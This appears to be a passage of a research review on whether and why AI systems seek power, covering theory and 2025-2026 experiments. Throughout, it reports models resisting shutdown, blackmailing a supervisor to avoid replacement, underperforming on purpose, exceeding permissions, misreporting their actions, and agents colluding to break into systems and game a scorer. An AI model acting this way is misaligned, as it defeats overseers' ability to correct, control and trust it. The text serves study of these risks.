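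Amodei thinks human-like models could still be dangerous. A model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction and enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. It might expect to rebel because its training data includes so many stories about rebellious machines, or decide that humanity deserves extermination for its treatment of animals. Only the first model would seek power for its own sake, but the danger in all three cases starts from something other than the usefulness of power for an ordinary task. Amodei also warns that companies use similar training methods and may build on a small number of base models, so the same defect could appear in many systems at once.

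Critics reply that power is useful because of how the world works, whatever the system's psychology. Companies want AI systems that get results, and training that rewards results will favour whatever works. A developer who builds a capable system with no interest in power may also face a competitor whose system is more inclined to seek it and wins more often.

Byrnes makes a related argument based on how AI systems gain their abilities. A system can imitate people, follow rules that people designed, or learn by searching for whatever achieves its objective. AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, used the third method, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to build a superhuman Go player without it. He thinks the same may be true of a system that founds and runs innovative companies. A system that imitates people picks up their restraint along with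 their skill, but learning by search doesn't provide that restraint. AI developers already combine imitation and search when they train a language model by reward to complete tasks, so in practice it matters how much of the human-like character gained from imitation survives that training.

The LessWrong page *The persona selection model* includes a suggestion about how the model might become less accurate. An assistant trained as an agent may at first gather information and resources to be helpful. Reasoning from that purpose each time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. Gathering resources then becomes a final goal, through a process much like the one Mill thought turned people into misers. The system would have acquired a human-like love of power without copying it from anyone.

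None of this shows that the character must give way. A programmer can understand an argument that taking over the world would help her finish her software and still feel no inclination to do it, because she learned to write code, not to do whatever makes code most likely to exist. A model could be like her, which is enough to support Amodei's claim that power-seeking isn't inevitable. But he gives little reason to expect a decent character to withstand years of further training for results.

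It is also uncertain whether a human-like character could guide a system much more intelligent than any human, because models have no real examples of such a system to imitate. In the discussion of *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, one participant responds that intelligence is only one feature of a character, so developers could increase it without changing the character's values. Many people remain decent as they gain knowledge and influence, which gives this view some support, but none has gained as much as a superintelligent machine would.

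### Keys and chests

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), are more optimistic about systems that reason in human language. They define a language agent as a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do next. Researchers placed some of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Moore was seeking a modest kind of power, but anyone could learn why by reading his plans.

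Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry about agents that can't tell means from ends. In an experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Reward had reinforced picking up keys along with opening chests, so the agent pursued both. Power is a reliable means to many ends, so an agent that learns this way could come to want power for its own sake.

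A language agent told to open chests would know that extra keys are useless and leave them on the floor. One trained robot was rewarded for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, so it flipped the brick upside down. A language agent wouldn't do this, because it would understand that its owner wanted the red brick on top of a blue one.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this should reduce the risk of catastrophe. They start from Carlsmith's 2021 figures, which imply roughly a 10% chance that people lose control catastrophically if someone builds human-level AI:

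$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx0.10$$

The first three factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, and that they succeed in permanently disempowering humanity. The last is the chance that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make the first and third much less likely and the second moderately less likely. If "much" means a tenfold reduction and "moderately" means a halving, the result falls to 0.05%. If they mean cuts of a half and a quarter, it is 1.9%. This roughly fortyfold gap comes entirely from how one reads those two words, so the calculation illustrates their opinion without adding evidence for it.

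Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument works best against the concern that an AI will accidentally acquire power as a final goal. It is much less effective against the concern that an AI will seek power as a means, because an agent that understands what keys are for will still collect them when it has chests to open. Likewise, a language agent that wanted to win a war or dominate a market could understand what power was for and seek it for that reason. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would add written limits, such as an instruction not to harm humans, and use a second model to check each plan for danger. The written limits work only if the agent gives them enough weight, and the checks work only if the written plan accurately describes what the agent is doing.

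They consider the possibility that the underlying model develops its own goals and slips them into the plans it writes. They answer that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and that anything it stored for later use would be readable in the agent's memory. This reasonably described the agents of 2023, but companies now train models specifically to act as agents, and Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models recognized during safety tests that it was being tested. A model that can work this out may also work out that its outputs have effects.

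A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked whether an agent with enough checks would be too slow to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect customers to prefer agents they can understand. But they concede that language agents may do worse at tasks that require practical know-how or experimentation, which would give companies a reason to rely more on training by reward.

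### Wanting the reward itself

An AI system trained by reward might come to want reward for its own sake, which would be the closest it has to a person's wish for pleasure. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably try to take control of whatever supplies the reward.

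In one thought experiment, a box accurately measures how well the world is going and shows the result on a screen as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out from experience what produces high rewards. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals whatever number the camera sees. As long as the camera points at the screen, everything the agent observes fits both hypotheses.

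An easy way to find out is to hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 at each step, a successful trick would earn 1, and the test uses up one step of work. Let $\pi$ be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, and $N$ the number of steps it cares about. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.2 at every step. If it is false, the agent loses 0.8 once. The test is worthwhile when

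$$0.2\,\pi N>0.8\,(1-\pi)$$

An agent that thinks the camera hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true will test it if the agent cares about more than 396 steps. An agent that cares about only ten steps will test it only if the chance is above about 29%.

The test will succeed, because the reward passes through the camera. The agent then has reason to keep the paper in place, and people are the most likely to take it away. Cohen and his colleagues argue that such an agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker could always run another check. That would bring it into conflict with people who need the energy for things such as growing food. The table lists their main assumptions, simplified, on the left and a way each could fail on the right.

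| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person | It never thinks of the camera |
| It plans rationally and knows when an experiment is worthwhile | It acts mostly from habit |
| It has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intend | Training gives it such a bias |
| Testing the hypotheses costs it little | People guard the camera and penalize any attempt |
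| An agent with enough ways to act could probably gain control of its reward | It has few ways to act |
| A much more advanced agent would beat people in a contest for control | People keep a decisive advantage |

The argument also assumes that the agent plans to get reward, which Turner questions. In his example, a cleaning robot learns to care about clean floors and has no interest in the button used to train it. Byrnes thinks it matters whether the robot can see the button. If an engineer presses it openly, Byrnes expects the robot to want the button pressed and eventually to grab it. An agent that wants reward would also protect that desire while rewriting its reward function to give infinite reward, and the engineers would lose their means of correcting it.

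Even an agent that does want reward might be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers systems with modest wants, such as reward, approval or continued existence, that developers could easily meet. Like an agent that is almost sure to complete a limited task, a satisfied system would have little to gain from a risky bid for power. Punishing a system may be less effective than satisfying it, because training against the misbehaviour developers catch may only teach it to avoid the kinds they can catch.

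Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't show that trained models want reward above all else. The most informative result Amodei describes comes from an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but some of the tasks rewarded cheating, and Claude cheated. In Amodei's account, Claude then decided it must be a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by changing the instructions to invite cheating, which they said would help them understand the environments.

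An agent that cared only about reward would have had no obvious reason to respond this way, because cheating earned reward whether or not the researchers had allowed it. The change in instructions altered what cheating implied about Claude's character, so the response fits Anthropic's account of personas better. But Claude did find and use the cheats, so the result doesn't rule out a wish for reward alongside other motives. Turner's point about pre-training also allows for such a wish, since language models can already think about reward when training with rewards begins.

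An AI system doesn't need human-like motives to seek power. The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument feels no rivalry and doesn't care about rank or admiration, and Russell's coffee robot doesn't even want reward for its own sake. Human-like motives can make a system more or less inclined to seek power, depending on what it wants and whether power could supply it. A system that wants applause could get it by controlling the audience, but one that wants the sincere approval of people who know what it has done would have reason to leave them free to disapprove.

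## What do experiments show about why trained models seek power?

A language model that blocks its own shutdown might be trying to keep running, or only to finish the maths problems on its list. Both motives can produce the same behaviour, so experimenters can only tell them apart by changing the situation to one where the two motives would lead to different behaviour.

Experimenters can make power useless for the task. A person who saves only to buy a train ticket will stop if train travel becomes free, but a miser will keep saving. Experimenters can also tell a model plainly that allowing a shutdown matters more than finishing the work, or offer it power when it has no task. The table shows roughly what to expect under each of five possible causes.

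| Cause of the behaviour | Power is useless for the task | Instructions put shutdown first | There is no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final wish for power or survival | Continues | Continues if the wish is stronger than obedience | Appears anyway |
| An instrumental reason | Stops | Stops if the model ranks the instruction above the task | Doesn't appear |
| Confusion about what the user wants | May continue | Stops | May appear |
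| Role-play | Depends on the story the model thinks it is in | Depends on the story | Depends on the story |
| A habit from training | Continues | May stop | Appears in familiar situations |

It is hard to tell a habit from a desire for something for its own sake, because both can persist after they stop being useful, as with the agent that kept collecting keys it couldn't use. The tests also can't show what every possible agent would do, but they don't depend on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random, because they are run on models that companies have built.

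### Shortcuts with and without a use

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran an experiment very close to the first test. They gave ten models seven jobs in a simulated workplace, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget job, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In two others, it was to interfere with the controls that were about to shut down a machine.

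Each model did each job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked whether the model had taken the shortcut. The models took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows counts calculated from the rates for each version.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Rules left vague | 14 |
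| Forbidden, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless for the job | 1 |
| Forbidden, but the official procedure can't finish the job | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that allowed the shortcut, because a model that wanted extra credits or control for their own sake could have taken them in either one. The models used the shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in only one when it wasn't. This is good evidence that they mostly took shortcuts to finish the job, although a few cloud credits may be too little to tempt an agent that wants power for its own sake.

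Describing success as critical made no difference, which is consistent with an instrumental motive. In the earlier break-even calculation, an agent breaks a rule only if $qr>p$, and making success more valuable doesn't affect that comparison. When the official procedure worked, the models finished the job 98.9% of the time. If $p$ is already about 0.99, higher stakes give the agent no new reason to cheat.

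Blocking the official procedure reduces $p$ to zero, so an agent that cared only about the job would take almost any shortcut that might work. The models took the shortcut far more often when the procedure was blocked, but they still avoided it in 82% of runs, so most of them evidently gave weight to something besides completing the task. In the budget job, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and said finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the same job unfinished.

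Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The shortcut was equally useful to all of them, so its usefulness can't explain the whole difference. In a small follow-up where the official procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

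### Power on the job

Models also sought power more on harder tasks in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. They could do the routine maintenance they were assigned without gaining extra power. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks for unnecessary steps towards gaining power, such as a model giving itself lasting access to the system. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags.

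After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated rates from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could detect obvious cases, they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those it finished in five turns or fewer. We would expect this pattern if models sought power for instrumental reasons, because a struggling model has more to gain from extra access. But some of the flagged behaviour looks more like incompetence. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes finished a task, saw the name of the next one on its list and started work without waiting for instructions. It guessed what the task involved and changed things nobody had asked it to change.

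In some runs, the prompt warned that people would terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks with the threat alone and 2.0% without it, a difference too small to mean much. If the models had a strong wish to survive, we would expect the threat to increase power-seeking.

Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate was just below 70%, it went back to repair earlier failures and openly gave the threshold as its reason. The judge counted this as self-preservation. But the warning also included the standard the model had to meet, so a model trying only to do its job well might have done the same.

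### Does it matter whether resistance would work?

A larger experiment casts some doubt on the instrumental explanation. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one setting, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The experimenters recorded whether the assistant suppressed that message.

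They varied 12 features of the settings independently and collected 628,653 responses. The features included whether the model had a stated goal, whether its goal conflicted with people's plans, whether it faced replacement, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. They measured each feature's effect on the odds of misbehaviour, which for a rate $P$ are

$$\frac{P}{1-P}$$

On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by 1.17. The scale suits rare behaviour, where a few percentage points can be a large change.

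Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and people's plans, had some of the largest effects on misbehaviour. In 92% of the cases where either change had a clear effect, misbehaviour increased. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether misbehaving would work had only a small effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences.

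That seems to conflict with the sharp fall in *Instrumental Choices* when the shortcut became useless. The results may differ because the action in *Instrumental Choices* helped with a job the user had assigned, while in many of the institute's settings it helped the assistant avoid replacement or restriction. Models may respond more to whether an action helps with their job than to whether it protects them. But the institute's hints about what would work were often subtle, and the experimenters don't know whether the models noticed them.

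Goal conflict tended to matter more for the more capable models, especially recent versions of Claude. Much of this effect came from a setting where a user asked the assistant to email an objection to an urgent purchase of computer chips. When the purchase created a goal conflict, Claude often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. That counted as misbehaviour, but a cautious human assistant might have done the same.

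Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about how researchers find such behaviour. Their first tests usually produced none, so they had to revise the tests. Suppose a team keeps rewriting a scenario about a threatened AI system until the system misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The team has selected a version that happened to produce a high rate, so any change might lower the rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

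### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, where Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked models in 2025 to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the 13 models tested (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

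Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. In Thorstad's account, this reduced resistance to zero in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade told it to shut down even if this interrupted its work, and to 2% when Palisade told it that this took priority over any other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. Palisade's researchers considered a survival motive and unclear instructions as possible causes, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation".

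A team at Google DeepMind recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. It complied 7% of the time in the original version and 84% of the time when warned that it must allow the shutdown. When the instructions ranked shutdown above everything else and told the model to keep requesting problems, it complied every time, even when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

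In another version, the model was told to shut down after it had submitted its answers. Staying on no longer helped with the task, and all three models complied every time. This is the first test applied to survival itself, and the result counts heavily against a strong wish to keep running for its own sake. The models could still have a weak wish that the instruction overrides.

The DeepMind team blamed unclear instructions, because the model was told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them. Critics reply that the instrumental argument predicts exactly this kind of resistance, where a model resists shutdown to finish its task. The two explanations are compatible, since Russell's coffee robot also has a task and no clear rule about what to do if someone wants to switch it off. The DeepMind result shows that a clear rule can outweigh an instrumental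 reason in today's models, but someone has to foresee the conflict and write the rule.

Gemini may also have treated the task as a puzzle. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original version, Gemini wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Someone in an escape room might react similarly if told that picking up the key would end the game.

Thorstad accepts that the Palisade tests show some resistance to shutdown, but doubts that they provide much evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The tests used only one kind of task, which involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained after Palisade clarified its instructions came from Grok 4.

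A model may refuse even a clear stop order if it doubts who sent it. In *SysAdmin*, models received a message with the correct security code ordering them to abandon their task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded better proof that the order was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the orders as attempts to trick it, reasoning that real ones would arrive through a different channel. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. A model that refuses for this reason may be trying to obey the right people, even though its refusal keeps them from stopping it.

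Unclear instructions can also make a model look as if it is scheming. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which a model learns that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, its developers won't release it and will remove some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. The models could have been trying to protect themselves.

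R1's reasoning suggested a different explanation. According to the instructions, the developers wanted to find out whether they could release the model, and R1 often concluded that they wanted it to score low enough for release. Kroiz and colleagues removed the misleading sentence and moved the policy to a less prominent place, but made clear that it still applied. The rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3. The consequences do not seem to have been enough to make either model fail on purpose once it understood the task.

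### Blackmail without an assigned goal

The strongest experimental evidence for something like a final wish to survive comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic. Models read fictional company emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut them down that afternoon. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

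The models may have used blackmail as a means to achieve their assigned goal, which conflicted with the company's plans. So the experimenters also tested a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its planned replacement was the only source of conflict with the company. The emails said that the new system would have the same goals as the model. Most of the models still used blackmail.

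On Bostrom's account, an agent has little reason to resist replacement by a system that will carry on its work. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, which suggests a wish to survive for its own sake. But others doubted that the replacement had the same goals, or reasoned that their removal must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

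The version without a goal comes close to the third test, but the models still had a job handling email and a situation to deal with. Role-play is also hard to rule out. An affair, a deadline and an incriminating message resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing may continue it the way such stories usually go. Kroiz and colleagues recommend realistic settings without such cues, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a model acted on a motive of its own or followed the cues.

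This evidence is also becoming dated. Järviniemi and colleagues reused some of the scenarios, with leaks of confidential information in place of blackmail, and tested 23 models, including newer ones. Across all their settings, conflicts and threats still tended to increase misbehaviour, but conflicts did so more consistently.

Other tests suggest that goals in a prompt often supply the motive. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that such goals significantly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived people. In some tests, GPT-5 deliberately did badly to keep abilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. Fortune (2026) describes a similar result from Google DeepMind. When prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage something to preserve itself fell almost to zero. Companies rarely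 include such emphasis in real prompts.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 University of California study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, found a kind of resistance that doesn't fit this pattern. It tested whether AI models would protect other AI models from shutdown. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the model's task or goals. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had had positive interactions.

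Protecting another model isn't self-preservation, and it is harder to explain as a means of finishing a task when the task isn't emphasized. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a sympathetic motive led the model to take power away from people. Human-like kindness may therefore not make AI systems easier to control, since a model may extend it to other machines.

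### Does training with rewards increase power-seeking?

The habit explanation predicts that models will keep doing whatever helped them earn rewards in training. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of text-based adventure games, to test whether agents that pursued points would behave less ethically. It was an early attempt to study rewards and power-seeking together. Power often helps a player get ahead in these games, so they are better for testing whether an agent will use power than for finding out why it wants power.

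In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six categories of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, self-copying and pretending to share people's aims. A second model judges whether each response contains such behaviour or reasoning.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to test copies of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that its developers had released from many stages of its later training. The developers first trained the model on example responses, then taught it to favour preferred responses over others, and finally rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

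| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training by reward | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen before training by reward began. It peaked early in that stage, then fell well below where it had started. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after training on examples. In these models, longer training by reward didn't steadily increase the behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewards for correct maths or code give a model little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself. Training an agent to run a business might have a different effect.

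The height of the peak is uncertain because a second AI judge, scoring the same responses, agreed with the first on only 55% of tasks at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version. The fall after the peak could also mean that the model became less likely to write about such plans, without any change in what it would do.

Some of the prompts come close to requesting the behaviour. In one, a model helping to organise a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend is asked for its plans, including any steps that people might not immediately notice, and whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that suggests something underhand may just be answering the question. The tasks also give the model a purpose that the behaviour could serve, so they can't show whether the model wants something for its own sake or as a means to that purpose.

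### Agents that wanted to know the score

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the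 scoring worked.

On this account, the agents had a narrow instrumental motive: they broke into the platform for information that might improve their results. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne similarly argue that an advanced agent would investigate and then interfere with whatever supplies its reward. But the agents may have cared about the score because it measured success at their assigned task, not because they wanted reward itself. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

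The incident also shows why low rates in laboratory tests are only mildly reassuring. *SysAdmin* gave a single model at most 25 turns per task, and the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were also short. Neither let hundreds of agents share discoveries for days. An agent trying only to get a good score can also do a lot of damage, even if it doesn't seek power for its own sake.

The language model GLM-5.3 has also occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make the behaviour more common later. Højmark and Newman (2026) report this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found it while reading transcripts at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Nobody had prompted the model to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

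This looks like an early form of goal-content integrity, Bostrom's term for protecting one's current goals. Højmark and Newman say the goals GLM-5.3 was protecting appeared to match its developers' intentions, but a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Such a model could behave well during training so that its goals survived, then pursue them after release. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts to work out what training would reward. If so, the model may have first thought about future training to get higher rewards, and only later to consider what kind of agent it should be.

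OpenAI has published similar examples from an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour because training could reinforce it, and sometimes considered this but went ahead anyway. In other cases it wrote requests for the developers to exclude its output from training or even give it a negative reward. A model pursuing only reward would have no obvious reason to request less of it, so these requests suggest that something else also influenced its behaviour.

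Other cases would be harder to interpret. Suppose a model thinks one answer is correct but considers giving the expected one so that training won't weaken its honesty. If it then gives the expected answer, it also earns the reward, so we couldn't tell from its choice whether it was protecting its honesty or trying to score well.

### Can a model's written reasoning reveal its motive?

Much of this evidence comes from what models write before they act, which is useful because the same action can have different causes. *SysAdmin* required models to record their thoughts separately from their commands, which helped the judge distinguish a technical mistake from a deliberate attempt to gain access. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues looked at 83 cases in which the record suggested that a model had taken a shortcut to finish its job. In 78 of them, the model's text linked the shortcut to the job,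 and in 74, the model had tried the official procedure first.

But what a model writes can be wrong about what it did. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have shut down a machine, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer of credits as approved by finance. The models may have been lying, or may have lost track of what they had done. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues treated written reasoning as evidence that other evidence can overturn, and based their main results on the state of the simulated computer.

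A model may also give different accounts of the same action. In a number-guessing game that Kroiz and colleagues describe, some models cheat by reading the file that contains the answer. When researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking about this as a continuation of its own game, it called the action legitimate 80% of the time. It never did so when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. Its answer apparently depended on whether it was defending its own conduct, so asking a model isn't a reliable way to find out why it acted.

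Training can make a model's reasoning harder to interpret even when the model writes a lot. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, a model's speculation about tests and rewards could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test but misjudge it, for example by concluding that the testers want it to follow dangerous instructions. It would then look harmful while trying to do what it thought they wanted.

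A transcript may not be genuine. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed. Investigators who rely on transcripts need other evidence of what the agents did before they can infer why they did it.

*Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, starts from the premise that behaviour alone can't establish a bad motive, because confusion can produce the same action. It recommends six simulated settings for practising how to form and investigate hypotheses about a model's motives. The DeepMind team and Kroiz and colleagues similarly looked for a possible explanation in the model's reasoning, changed the instructions to remove that cause, and checked whether the behaviour stopped.

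Researchers could do the same with the reasoning about training in GLM-5.3, varying only whether the model has reason to believe that its actions will affect later training. If its actions changed along with its reasoning, that would be much better evidence that it was trying to protect its goals.
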